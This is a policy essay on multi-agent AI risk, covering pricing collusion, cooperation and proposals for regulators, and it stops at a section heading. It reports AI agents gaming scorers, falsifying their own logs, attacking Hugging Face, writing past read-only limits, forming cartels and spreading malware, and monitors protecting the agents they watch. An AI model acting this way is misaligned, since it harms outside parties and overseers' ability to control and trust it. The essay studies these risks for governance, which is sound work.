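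Bichler and colleagues conclude that a competition authority can't audit such agents by examining only the prompt and the underlying model. It also needs to know what information the agents receive and how they give their answers. An authority would need time to learn how to do this, which is a reason to warn it early. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because "collusion" has a particular legal meaning, but they do address their warning to competition authorities.

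The experiments also suggest that governments hold some of the better remedies. Garra repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with a cheaper model and got a weaker result. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, 76 per cent of the runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. Garra then tested three ways to lower prices. A warning in the prompt reduced them but did not remove the problem. Charging the agents expected damages, modelled on antitrust enforcement, brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding an active new competitor lowered them further. Developers can add the warning themselves, but damages depend on the law, and keeping a market open to new competitors is largely a job for competition policy.

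All of this happened in simulated markets. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), names only two studies of real markets, one of them the study of German petrol stations, and says that research has reached "no overall consensus". Language-model pricing is too new for anyone to have observed it at scale, though *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. In March 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar. As TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law* explains, the investigation concerns hotel chains suspected of sharing sensitive information through a pricing tool, so it isn't a case of AI agents that learned to collude by themselves.

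### AI systems that check one another

AI systems can produce far more work than anyone can read, so people have one system check another. This also relies on a kind of rivalry between the systems. Hammond and colleagues warn that such arrangements fail if the systems side with each other, though they don't tie this warning to any one method.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent completes 10,000 pieces of work and 100 of them contain something its owner would forbid. A checker that catches nine in ten of these lets 10 through. A second, equally good checker that makes its mistakes independently leaves only 1. But if both checkers collude with the agent, all 100 get through and the owner has two approvals on file for each. The owner might have been better off with no checkers, because then someone would have known to look. A third checker that also colluded wouldn't help.

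Unlike price-fixing, this is a problem that developers usually want to solve. Luo and colleagues trained a model not to approve unproven work, which suggests that developers can make some progress. Governments still need to know about the problem because they may come to rely on the same arrangement. A regulator that accepts one AI system's approval as proof that another is safe needs some reason to think the two are independent, and testing either system alone can't provide it.

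### The attack on Hugging Face

Until the summer of 2026, nearly all the evidence about advanced AI agents colluding arguably came from simulations. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine what the agents had done, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

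OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several different models, to work on hacking exercises. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received exercises that were impossible because of an oversight, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scoring worked.

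This met both parts of the definition of collusion. The agents worked together against the intentions of the people responsible for them and at the expense of a company that had no part in the test. Agents joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. As a group they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the rest. Testing each agent separately could easily have missed this collusion.

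The agents were also good at cooperating in the ordinary sense. They shared what they had learned, divided up the work, and developed rules for when an agent should hold off or could veto a plan. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Communication and institutions are two of the four skills that the founders of Cooperative AI wanted AI systems to have, and the agents used both against the people running the test. Some agents also falsified small parts of their own records, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, which should worry anyone who plans to supervise agents by reading their logs.

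OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed apart from the redactions noted in the report. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". The counts are therefore approximate, but an error of a few hundred messages would hardly change the overall findings.

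The incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate on a large scale without being asked. It is weaker evidence about markets, because the agents wanted much the same thing and weren't competing for the same customers. They were also trying to fool the scoring system, which is different from a checker colluding with them. They were taking a hacking test, so they had the skills and a reason to look for weaknesses. An agent that handles invoices may be less inclined to look for them.

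One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since proposed that independent researchers investigate such incidents more thoroughly and ask, among other things, whether different instances of a model colluded. A government could make such investigations compulsory, but it is unlikely to ask about collusion if nobody has told it that AI systems can collude.

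### The British regulators' paper

On 31 March 2026, a little over three months before the attack, British regulators published their own warning in *The Future of Agentic AI*. The paper came from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom.

The paper calls the risk of algorithmic collusion "significant" and says that collusion may arise without anyone intending it. Its examples come from experiments on price-setting, bidding and financial markets, including one in which language models divided up markets between them. It also says that agents might develop hidden ways of communicating, and notes that people can covertly train AI systems to hide messages in ordinary text. Harm could come from a whole network of agents even if each agent looked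 harmless. The DRCF cites the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues when it suggests that hidden collusion might occur at scale, so the field's warning reached these regulators.

The DRCF pointed out that all the experimental results came from controlled or simulated conditions. That was a fair description in March, but the Hugging Face attack has since made it out of date for collusion in general. It still holds for language-model agents that set prices.

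The paper describes the benefits before it turns to the risks. Agents could compare products, switch a household to a better deal and help disabled people with services that are hard to use. The insurer Allianz has seven specialised agents that work together on a single claim for spoiled food. Regulators can use AI too, and the CMA already uses it to look for rigged bids in public procurement, on which Britain spends more than £300 billion a year. The paper devotes little more than one of its 41 pages specifically to collusion. The DRCF also states that the paper "should not be taken as an indication of current or future policy" by its members. The law firm Lewis Silkin nonetheless presented it as a warning in *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026).

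Someone who wants governments to hear about collusion first might think the paper doesn't go far enough. It suggests, for example, that "transparency agents" could one day monitor dealings between AI systems and record who was responsible for what. This would be useful, but the paper doesn't discuss what would happen if the monitors sided with the systems they were monitoring.

### Whether the warning would discourage useful coordination

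The obvious risk of warning about collusion first is that officials whose first examples are price-fixing and the Hugging Face attack will conclude that AI agents shouldn't talk to one another at all. A rule against it would be easy to write, but it would also prevent self-driving cars from agreeing which goes first at a junction, and two companies' agents from settling a dispute before it reaches court.

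In the examples of the sellers and the fishing fleets, a blanket rule would protect the buyers but deprive the fleets and the town of a healthy fish stock. American antitrust law has already been used against fishing cooperatives whose agreements may have helped conservation.

The DRCF's paper shows how easily this could happen with AI agents. It mentions that Agent2Agent, a shared standard that lets agents from different companies communicate, could help customers avoid being locked in to one supplier. A page later, in its discussion of hidden strategies, it lists the same standard among the faster alternatives to ordinary language that agents might adopt. An official who remembered only the later passage might restrict the standard despite its possible benefit to customers.

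The best reply is that an accurate warning about collusion would also give governments reason not to ban communication. The pricing agents reached $1.80 without exchanging messages, so a ban would not have helped their customers. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated even though they weren't meant to. In the experiments, prices fell mainly because of changes to the market or the incentives, such as more competitors, damages for overcharging, or less access to a rival's past prices. These measures would still allow two cars to cooperate to avoid a crash.

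The CMA's post also suggests that a regulator can warn about collusion without condemning the technology. In it, the CMA tells businesses that pricing software may learn to collude, but also that using AI in pricing isn't "inherently problematic" and that much depends on the market and the design. However, competition authorities have a lot of practice at drawing such distinctions, and other parts of government may have less.

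Useful coordination will often have defenders anyway. Carmakers want their cars to avoid accidents, and an insurer whose agents process claims together will object to a rule that keeps them apart. But this part of the reply is weaker for the kind of cooperation Dafoe cares about most, such as agents that help rival states reach an agreement neither could reach alone. No company stands to make much money from that kind of cooperation, and it could easily be lost if the officials involved had heard only about collusion. Warning about collusion first therefore seems sensible when briefing a competition authority or an agency that plans to have AI systems supervise one another, but it is harder to justify when briefing a foreign ministry.

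## The case for one message about multi-agent risk

An adviser briefing a competition authority and a foreign ministry could tell both that AI agents will soon interact on a large scale, and that these agents may fail to cooperate when people want them to, or may collude. The Cooperative AI Foundation has taken roughly this approach with governments, grouping both problems as multi-agent risk and asking for measures meant to address them together.

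There is little public record of these dealings. A search found no formal response by the Foundation to a government consultation, and no evidence that it had submitted to a parliament. NIST, the American standards agency, received over 80 substantive comments on the security of AI agents in March 2026, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, but the search didn't establish whether the Foundation sent one. The record consists of talks, reports, articles and the Foundation's own accounts of meetings, and only some of these addressed officials directly.

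### What the Foundation has asked for

The earliest record is from December 2023, when Hammond, the Foundation's research director, spoke at a workshop for AI safety researchers. He said that his team was "working with, or about to propose" tests of multi-agent safety for the AI Safety Institute that Britain was then setting up, and he asked the audience for ideas. He didn't say what the tests would measure. They might have looked for failures to cooperate or for collusion, since the classification he had just presented covered both. A search found no follow-up, so the remark is evidence of a plan, not of advice that any government received.

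The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) gives highlights of discussions at a retreat in California that June. The participants came from industry, universities and nonprofits, but the Foundation thought their conclusions mattered for policymaking. The paper puts both halves of the message in one sentence, which states that fine-tuning (the further training that shapes how a model behaves) should include "pro-social cooperative behaviour" while reducing collusive, coercive or deceptive behaviour. The highlights don't define "pro-social", though the term has to distinguish good cooperation from bad here.

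The participants also wanted tests in which several agents interact, agent identifiers, tools for tracking agents' actions, and clear liability when agents cause harm. They expected private companies to build much of this. As an early step towards testing standards, the Foundation pointed to the Concordia Contest, which it was running with Google DeepMind and several universities. The contest was meant to help find out what makes an agent cooperative, so this early step concerned the desirable kind of cooperation.

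The highlights also suggest confidential bargaining of the kind Dafoe later described to 80,000 Hours, in which the AI system erases everything it has heard if no deal is possible. The same document therefore proposes both agents whose behaviour can be traced and negotiations that leave no record of what the parties offered. These proposals don't conflict when governments are negotiating to end a dispute, but if two hotel chains are discussing room rates, an investigator would need the missing record.

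The February 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues makes the most detailed requests, although it carries a note that it doesn't necessarily reflect the views of the Foundation, its trustees or its funders. Its governance section begins by describing many multi-agent risks as collective action problems. Everyone would benefit from safer interactions, but each company has too little reason to pay for them and will probably do too little on its own.

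Hammond and colleagues therefore suggest that governments fund research and support tests of several agents together. Developers may need to test their agents jointly, because the agents will interact in the real world, but may be reluctant to reveal commercial secrets to one another. Governments could bring developers together through bodies such as the AI safety institutes. New kinds of documentation could show which products depend on the same models and data, since agents that share a component may all fail at once.

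The section also recommends identifiers, which could aid monitoring and help agents trust one another, and ways to undo an agent's actions. Companies already have a reason to build some of this infrastructure, such as communication protocols, which make agents more useful and bring in money. Tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents are less profitable, so Hammond and colleagues think they may need government support.

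They describe two gaps in liability law. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or should have expected it, the law may hold nobody responsible. If several agents caused the harm together, a court has to divide the blame between their owners. Joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the whole sum from any one of those responsible, could help with the second problem once courts have solved the first. Governments could also subsidise access to AI, so that people with weak agents aren't at the mercy of people with strong ones. This would help the buyers in the example of the two sellers.

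The report builds its classification on cooperation, but its governance section uses the words "cooperation" and "collusion" only once each. "Cooperation" appears in a hope that agents could help people make collective decisions, and "collusion" in advice about financial markets. That advice contradicts the report's earlier chapter on collusion. The governance section suggests that *reducing* the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change, may weaken the incentive for algorithms to collude, while the chapter says that *increasing* it can obstruct collusion. Both passages cite the same 2022 study by Cartea and colleagues. The slip is small in a long report, but an official who relied on the governance section would do the opposite of what the earlier chapter implies.

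In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (August 2025), Foundation staff members Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz praised the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as the first governance framework to acknowledge risks from interacting agents. They asked for registries of models, unique identifiers, central reporting of incidents, and common infrastructure through which agents could coordinate and settle conflicts. They compared agents to ships, which broadcast their position and follow shared rules.

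The comparison works well for miscoordination, because two captains both want to avoid a collision. It works less well for collusion, because a harbour master who can see where every ship is still doesn't know whether the shipping companies have agreed on their freight rates.

That December, the Cooperative AI Foundation took part in the Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI governance, and hosted a House of Lords reception for the speakers. The Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) names two central strands of its field: avoiding the systemic risks that advanced agents create together, and building AI tools that help people cooperate.

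The most direct evidence of what officials heard comes from a private discussion there about "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that every country would treat as unacceptable. The Foundation's representatives told policymakers, diplomats and technical experts that agents might collude to manipulate users, or might together create a biological threat through actions that were each harmless on their own. They argued that monitoring for red lines had to cover groups of agents as well as single models. In another private discussion, on serious incidents, they said that trouble could spread through networks of agents as it does in a market crash, and that incident reporting needed coordination.

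By the Foundation's account, its contributions to both discussions concerned the risks. It mentions tools that help people cooperate in the account's introduction, but not among the points it reports making to participants, though it says it gives only a few examples. A diplomat might therefore have heard about the risks but little about the potential benefits.

The most recent request came from a workshop in Paris that the Foundation held in 2026 with the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* announcement of 2 September sets out five areas for action:

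- Identify: standard identifiers for agents and registries of models.
- Evaluate: tests of how agents behave with other systems, covering conflict, collusion and adversarial influence.
- Monitor: continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do.
- Report: ways to report incidents before they spread.
- Incentivise: liability, insurance and procurement standards that encourage "responsible behaviour and cooperation across the AI ecosystem".

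Forty experts attended the workshop, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the page for a seminar eight days after the announcement. One of the seminar's speakers chaired the European committee drafting AI standards. The seminar was to cover who should carry out the five actions, which suggests that the Foundation hadn't decided.

### Whose cooperation the Foundation means

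The memo's announcement asks governments to test for collusion and to reward cooperation. These requests probably concern different parties, although on a quick reading both seem to be about agents. The tests look for collusion between agents, whereas liability, insurance and procurement standards apply to companies. The announcement also recommends collaboration between developers, regulators and others, so "cooperation across the AI ecosystem" probably means cooperation between institutions.

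An official would still have to work out what "cooperation" means in each text. The 2024 highlights use "ecosystem" for the surroundings in which developers deploy agents. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz write about "safe AI cooperation" and, a few paragraphs later, about the duty of states to cooperate at sea. In the Athens account, cooperation is something people do, while agents that work together mostly cause trouble. The Foundation's texts use the word in four ways, and it helps to consider each alongside the harm that kind of cooperation could do.

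| Who cooperates | Where the idea appears | How it could harm outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI with AI | Cooperative AI Foundation in 2024, on training agents to be pro-social | Two sellers' agents keep their prices high |
| AI with people | Hammond and colleagues, on getting agents to work with humans to limit joint harms | An agent helps its user mislead a regulator |
| People with people | Cooperative AI Foundation in 2025, on tools that help people cooperate | Rival managers fix prices through a confidential AI mediator |
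| Institutions with one another | Cooperative AI Foundation in 2026, on incentives across the ecosystem | Developers who meet to plan safety tests also discuss what to charge |

The harms are illustrations, and the last is probably the least likely. But they show that separating the four meanings removes only part of the difficulty. People were colluding long before there were AI agents, and a tool that helps them find agreements will help some of them find bad ones. So the Foundation can't keep its two messages separate by applying the one about cooperation to people and the one about collusion to agents.

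The meaning of "cooperation" also affects what a government is supposed to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *What Would Success Look Like* reports that participants at one of the Foundation's retreats discussed AI tools for bargaining and for helping people understand the world, and recommended trying new solutions in California, Taiwan and Estonia. Here a government is a customer or a host for experiments, but when the subject is cooperation between agents, it is more often a regulator. An official who has heard only that the Foundation promotes cooperation wouldn't know which role it had in mind.

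### One set of tests, identifiers and reports

The practical argument for a single heading is that much of the same equipment can be used to study both cooperation and collusion. A test that puts twenty agents in a simulated market can show whether they reach useful deals, fight or fix prices. Building the market is most of the work, so it would be wasteful for two agencies to build separate ones, one to study cooperation and the other to look for cartels.

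As with the training games, the tests would have to score outsiders' losses as well as cooperation. Otherwise, two sellers who kept their prices at 8 would get full marks. Sharing the equipment saves money, but someone must still decide whose losses to count.

Identifiers have two uses as well. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on the shared systems that agents will need, points out that linking an agent's actions to a person or company can help establish trust and discourage misconduct. A supplier would want to know whose agent had placed an order, and a competition authority would want to know whose agents had fixed prices in a market.

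Incident reports may be the best example, because the person who first notices a problem often can't tell what kind it is. A customer who came across the $24 million textbook on Amazon might have wrongly suspected a cartel. If a reporting system had covered only collusion, the customer would have had to diagnose the problem before reporting it.

Events in 2026 added a stronger argument, that a developer who corrects one failure can cause another. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a post by the Foundation's research strategist, describes two cases. In one, OpenAI believes that subagent training, in which agents learn to take tasks from a coordinating agent, contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. The training is supposed to make agents work well together, but it seems to have made them too ready to defer to one another.

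In the other case, Anthropic introduced training to help Claude resist hostile agents. Claude then threatened rivals, refused refunds and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing businesses. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and some training in running a business. The behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without either. Training meant partly to protect Claude from other agents had apparently contributed to both conflict and collusion. A government that had warned Anthropic only about exploitation by hostile agents might have welcomed the training to resist them.

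Conflict between agents can also be serious in its own right. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents shared the code of one program but were told to convert it to different programming languages. They tried to shut one another down, and some attacked the others with self-replicating malware. This experiment suggests that agents too committed to their own tasks are dangerous too. An official who knew only the Hugging Face example might instead conclude that the safest agents are those that refuse to go along with others.

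Other cases support testing agents in groups. Anderson cites a hacking group that got past Claude's safeguards by dividing a campaign into harmless-looking tasks and giving them to separate agents. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories. Hammond had hoped to propose tests to the institute's predecessor. Whether or not the institute ever received that proposal, it now has its own evidence that such tests matter.

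Developers have done little of this testing so far. According to Anderson, Vending Bench Arena is the only multi-agent test in the documents that companies publish about their models, apart from some basic ones for Anthropic's Opus 5. The forum post *Safety's Second Way* says that OpenAI failed to monitor multi-agent risks it already knew about, and that safety researchers then discussed the attack mainly as if the danger lay in single models. If even specialists overlook multi-agent risk, that is some reason to teach officials about it in general before teaching them about its specific kinds.

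At least one government has adopted a similar heading. Australia commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), which appeared in August. The heading evidently makes sense to people who have to organise a government's work, although the report isn't a Foundation document and its title doesn't show where the idea came from.

### The trade-off under the heading

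A single list of measures makes them all look like protections. But some of them, such as identifiers, also help AI systems cooperate, and whatever makes cooperation easier may make collusion easier.

In the example of the two sellers, undercutting gains a seller 10 at once but costs it 15 on every later day, because the other seller charges 5 from then on. Suppose *p*, the chance that another day follows, is 0.6, which is high enough to sustain the price of 8. Suppose also that the sellers are online agents without identifiers, and that on each later day an agent that has undercut has a 50% chance of returning under a new name and passing for an honest newcomer.

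The other seller's punishment now continues only if another day follows and the seller that undercut is still recognisable. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The expected later loss is 15 × 0.3/0.7, or about 6.4, which is less than the 10 gained by undercutting, so the high price collapses and the buyers benefit. If the government introduces permanent identifiers to make agents accountable, the expected loss rises to 15 × 0.6/0.4 = 22.5. The agents can then sustain the high price, which costs the buyers 30 a day.

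The two fishing fleets face the same payoffs, so identifiers would also let them hold back their catch, and the town would gain 30 a day. An official who had heard that identifiers reduce multi-agent risk would be right about the fishery but wrong about the shop.

The numbers are invented, but some evidence supports the same conclusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level when only one of the two agents could see its rival's past prices. Identifiers and reputation systems provide the same kind of information about a partner's past behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation held a seminar on auditing collusion in April 2026 and another in July on how reputation supports cooperation. Both are sensible subjects, but research on reputation would also be useful to agents trying to collude.

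One reply is that a government can often separate the two uses of a measure by controlling who sees the information. A competition authority could use a register to trace every agent to its owner without letting rival sellers recognise each other. In the fishery, the authority could open the register to the fleets. This would keep most of the benefit of identifiers, but somebody would have to decide, market by market, whether cooperation was welcome. The single heading doesn't remove that decision and may make it easier to forget.

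The division of labour that Hammond and colleagues propose is also a partial answer. If companies build the profitable communication tools anyway, and governments support the neglected tools for monitoring and reporting, public money goes mostly to watching agents rather than helping them cooperate. The arrangement would still neglect agents that help rival states reach a settlement.

The Cooperative AI Foundation treats the trade-off more openly in its research programme than in its requests to governments. Its *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes studying individual traits of agents, partly to inform regulation. It makes no claim about which traits are desirable, because that depends on an agent's other traits and on where it is deployed. One of these traits is patience, or how much an agent values the future. Patience helped the pricing agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent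 Collusion* keep prices high, but it would be desirable in agents that managed a fishery.

A readiness to punish is similar. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, gives it as an example of a tendency that can support cooperation or lead to conflict, depending on the context. It could also support collusion, as it does between the two sellers.

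Studying traits in this way could eventually give regulators more useful guidance than a general warning, so that they could ask for patient agents in one setting and forbid them in another. But the work is at an early stage, and according to the same post, commercial pressure will make some traits hard to regulate. In those cases, governments can only limit the damage.

Anderson provides the most direct reply to the charge that the Foundation hides the trade-off. He writes that "we will face a difficult balance of achieving cooperation while avoiding collusion and conflict", and warns against treating collusion as the only way things can fail. He also says that researchers are far from understanding how to strike the balance. Anderson is on the Foundation's staff, so critics can't charge it with being unaware of the problem or unwilling to discuss it in public.

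But Anderson was writing mainly for researchers, and his post ends by inviting them to apply for jobs. A week later, the announcement of the governance memo listed both conflict and collusion as things to test for, but didn't mention that reducing one might increase the other. It would take only a sentence or two to tell officials that they should decide where they want competition before adopting a measure that helps agents trust one another, because it can also help the agents collude.

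## The case for allowing open cooperation and restricting hidden coordination

Governments would have to make a great many rulings if they decided market by market where AI agents may cooperate. Some researchers propose regulating the conditions of cooperation instead. Agents could deal freely with one another on recorded channels that people can read, under public rules with real penalties. The authorities would act against coordination outside those channels. For example, two insurers' agents could exchange any number of messages about a claim, provided an investigator could read them later.

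Allowing open cooperation and restricting hidden coordination is attractive because an official can often check whether agents used a permitted channel without first working out whether their cooperation was good for outsiders. A record of messages would also help an inspector tell the two sellers from the two fishing fleets, whose payoffs and moves were identical, by showing whether the agents were discussing cod stocks.

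The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues more broadly in *Alignment is social* that AI systems should understand and follow the shared institutions through which people decide what is acceptable. She also discusses whether AI systems may need new digital institutions to help them do this.

### One hundred agents with a message board

On 3 September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study directly relevant to this proposal. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers asked 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. They gave the agents a public message board, private messages and a shared library, and told them to collaborate and not to cheat. Every proof that passed the automated checker went straight into the library. The agents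 could also report concerns through a feedback system, according to Kumari's *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026).

The agents solved 37 of the problems honestly in about an hour. One agent then found a weakness in the checker, and within half an hour the checker had accepted fraudulent proofs for the other 34. Much of the cheating spread through the library, where agents looking for good technique found fraudulent proofs and copied the method. Each problem also closed once an agent had submitted an accepted answer, so agents that stayed honest had fewer left to solve. The Next Web reports that nine agents dismissed the rule and another five cheated after first refusing. One agent decided that the warning in its instructions was "a bluff", since others had cheated and nothing had happened to them.

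Another 24 agents objected without being asked. They audited suspicious proofs, warned others on the board and in private, organised a boycott and suggested repairs to the checker. One of them confirmed the weakness, declined to use it and filed a report. The remaining 62 agents never noticed.

The objectors outnumbered the cheaters by 24 to 14 and used the same channels that had spread the cheating. The researchers concluded that depriving agents of legitimate channels encourages them to set up unmonitored ones. They recommended "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels", as quoted in The Indian Express. Drawing on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities look after shared resources, they also suggested penalties that start small and increase with repeated breaches, and rules that the participants help to make.

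But the cheaters still took every remaining problem, and the objectors' complaints went to an address that nobody read during the run. The open channels let agents see the cheating and later let researchers reconstruct it, but nobody with the power to stop it was watching. The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would have removed the means of auditing the agents without preventing the cheating. That seems only partly right. The agent that found the weakness might well have cheated alone, but without a library to copy from, the others would have had to find it themselves.

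### Channels that agents make for themselves

The claim that agents will build hidden channels if they have no open ones has some support. *DeepMind's cheating math agents; populist AI policies; and Forethought theorizes a nightwatchman* (Clark, 2026) describes 18,000 posts that researchers found on an obscure German wiki, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task involved looking things up on the web, and they were allowed to read pages but not write on them. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. Their activity fell sharply the day after OpenAI found out. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident and, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), has promised a framework for disclosing similar events. The agents that attacked Hugging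 Face had also set up what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called a secret internal message board.

These incidents show that a ban on communication can fail, and that people may then not know where to look. A permitted channel may not have prevented them. An agent seeking the answers to its test has little reason to ask for them on a board its examiners read, at least if it expects the examiners to object. DeepMind's agents did cheat openly, but they had seen that nobody was enforcing the rule.

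The two parts of the policy can work against each other, because the more often misconduct on an open channel is penalized, the more an agent gains by moving it to a hidden one. An open channel therefore has to offer something a hidden one can't, such as access to useful data or customers. This may be why "attractive" comes first on the DeepMind researchers' list.

### A written ban and an enforced rule

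The proposal also relies on public rules that someone enforces. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products. They could see 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits and kept private notes, but they couldn't message each other. The risk is that each firm will focus on one product and leave the other to its rival.

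The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three with the same model on both sides and three mixed. They ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements. The first had no rules against collusion. The second added a written ban to each firm's prompt. In the third, a program checked the public market data against fixed thresholds for signs of collusion, and a second program applied penalties from a published list. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. It could regain good standing by changing its behaviour, and every penalty went into a permanent log.

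The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Compared with no rules, enforced rules lowered the mean grade in all six pairings and by 1.28 standard deviations overall, which is conventionally a large effect. The written ban had no reliable effect. With two copies of GPT-5 Mini, collusion was worse under the ban (3.60, up from 2.93). Similarly, in Garra's pricing experiment, expected damages curbed collusion more than a warning in the prompt did.

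A penalty deters collusion if its size times the chance of receiving it is at least as large as the profit from colluding. In the example of the two sellers, each earns 15 more a day by holding the price at 8 than by competing. If a day of collusion has a one-in-four chance of being penalized, the penalty must be at least 60. If the sellers hide well enough to cut that chance to one in twenty, the penalty must be at least 300, which a small seller may not be able to pay. This is a good argument for making agents' dealings visible.

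The experiment provides less evidence about protecting buyers. The grades measure how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. The detection program monitored the same two things, so firms fined for high values had a reason to lower them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

A high grade doesn't necessarily mean that buyers paid more, either. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues that this one set out to replicate, firms often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If the two firms did this in opposite directions, the market would receive 85 units of each product. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total output, so both would sell for 57.50. If the firms had competed normally, with unit costs of 40 and 50, they would have made about 73 units of each product and the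 price would have been about 63.30. On these figures, dividing up the products would have left buyers slightly better off. Total profits fell by 16 per cent under the enforced rules, but the fines contributed to that.

The programs also had to keep imposing penalties. They issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. The experiment is therefore good evidence that language-model agents respond to penalties, but it supports constant enforcement more strongly than it supports relying on agents to obey rules they have read.

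### Measures that people use against cartels

People have had a long time to learn how to fight collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) groups human anti-collusion measures into five types and suggests how to adapt each to AI agents.

Sanctions discourage collusion by making the penalty larger than the gain. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. An AI agent could lose points in training, access to a tool or communication channel, or its place in a market. But if a regulator bars one model, its developer can easily release a slightly altered version under a new name.

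Leniency rewards the first member of a cartel to confess. MAN revealed the truck cartel and so avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues describe a version for pricing agents, which Banerjee proposed in 2023. Suppose that one of the two sellers, A, undercuts the price of 8, B retaliates by charging 5 from then on, and A's earnings fall from 40 a day to 25. The platform promises to make up the difference of 15 a day. With that promise, A earns an extra 10 at once by undercutting and loses nothing later, so it has no reason to hold the price. The same is true of B, so both should cut their prices immediately, and in theory the platform never pays anything.

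This scheme rewards agents for cutting prices. Schemes that reward reporting are limited because an agent can confess only to what it can recognise. Two agents that drifted into high prices through trial and error may have done nothing they could describe as a conspiracy. DeepMind's whistleblowers recognised the cheating and reported it without a reward, but their instructions had told them exactly what was forbidden.

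Auditors look for traces of collusion in records. Procurement authorities run statistical tests on bids, and operators of AI agents could log the agents' messages, prices and memory contents, then inspect a random sample. But agents built on the same model may act alike without coordinating, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of collusion.

AI systems would probably have to do much of the reading, and they may not be impartial. The computer scientist Dawn Song warns in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) that oversight breaks down if a monitoring model protects the agent it is watching. Some critics think the results of the experiment behind her warning came more from its set-up than from any natural tendency of AI systems to cooperate. Anderson points out that people may be able to monitor each agent separately but still be unable to monitor the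 group.

Market design can make collusion harder to sustain. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut its partners before they can see the bid and respond. Similar measures for AI agents include delaying information about rivals' moves, mixing agents built on different models and repeatedly changing agents' names. These measures also hinder legitimate cooperation, and changing names conflicts with the Cooperative AI Foundation's request to governments for agent identifiers.

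In this classification, governance means arranging who oversees whom. Independent observers sit in on the award of large construction contracts, and some regulators rotate staff so they don't grow too close to the companies they supervise. An AI developer could likewise deny the team that improves an agent's performance access to the settings of its collusion detector, and periodically change the monitoring models. But people can't review millions of interactions a day, and automatic oversight on that scale may have blind spots that agents learn to exploit.

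### When an open channel spreads the problem

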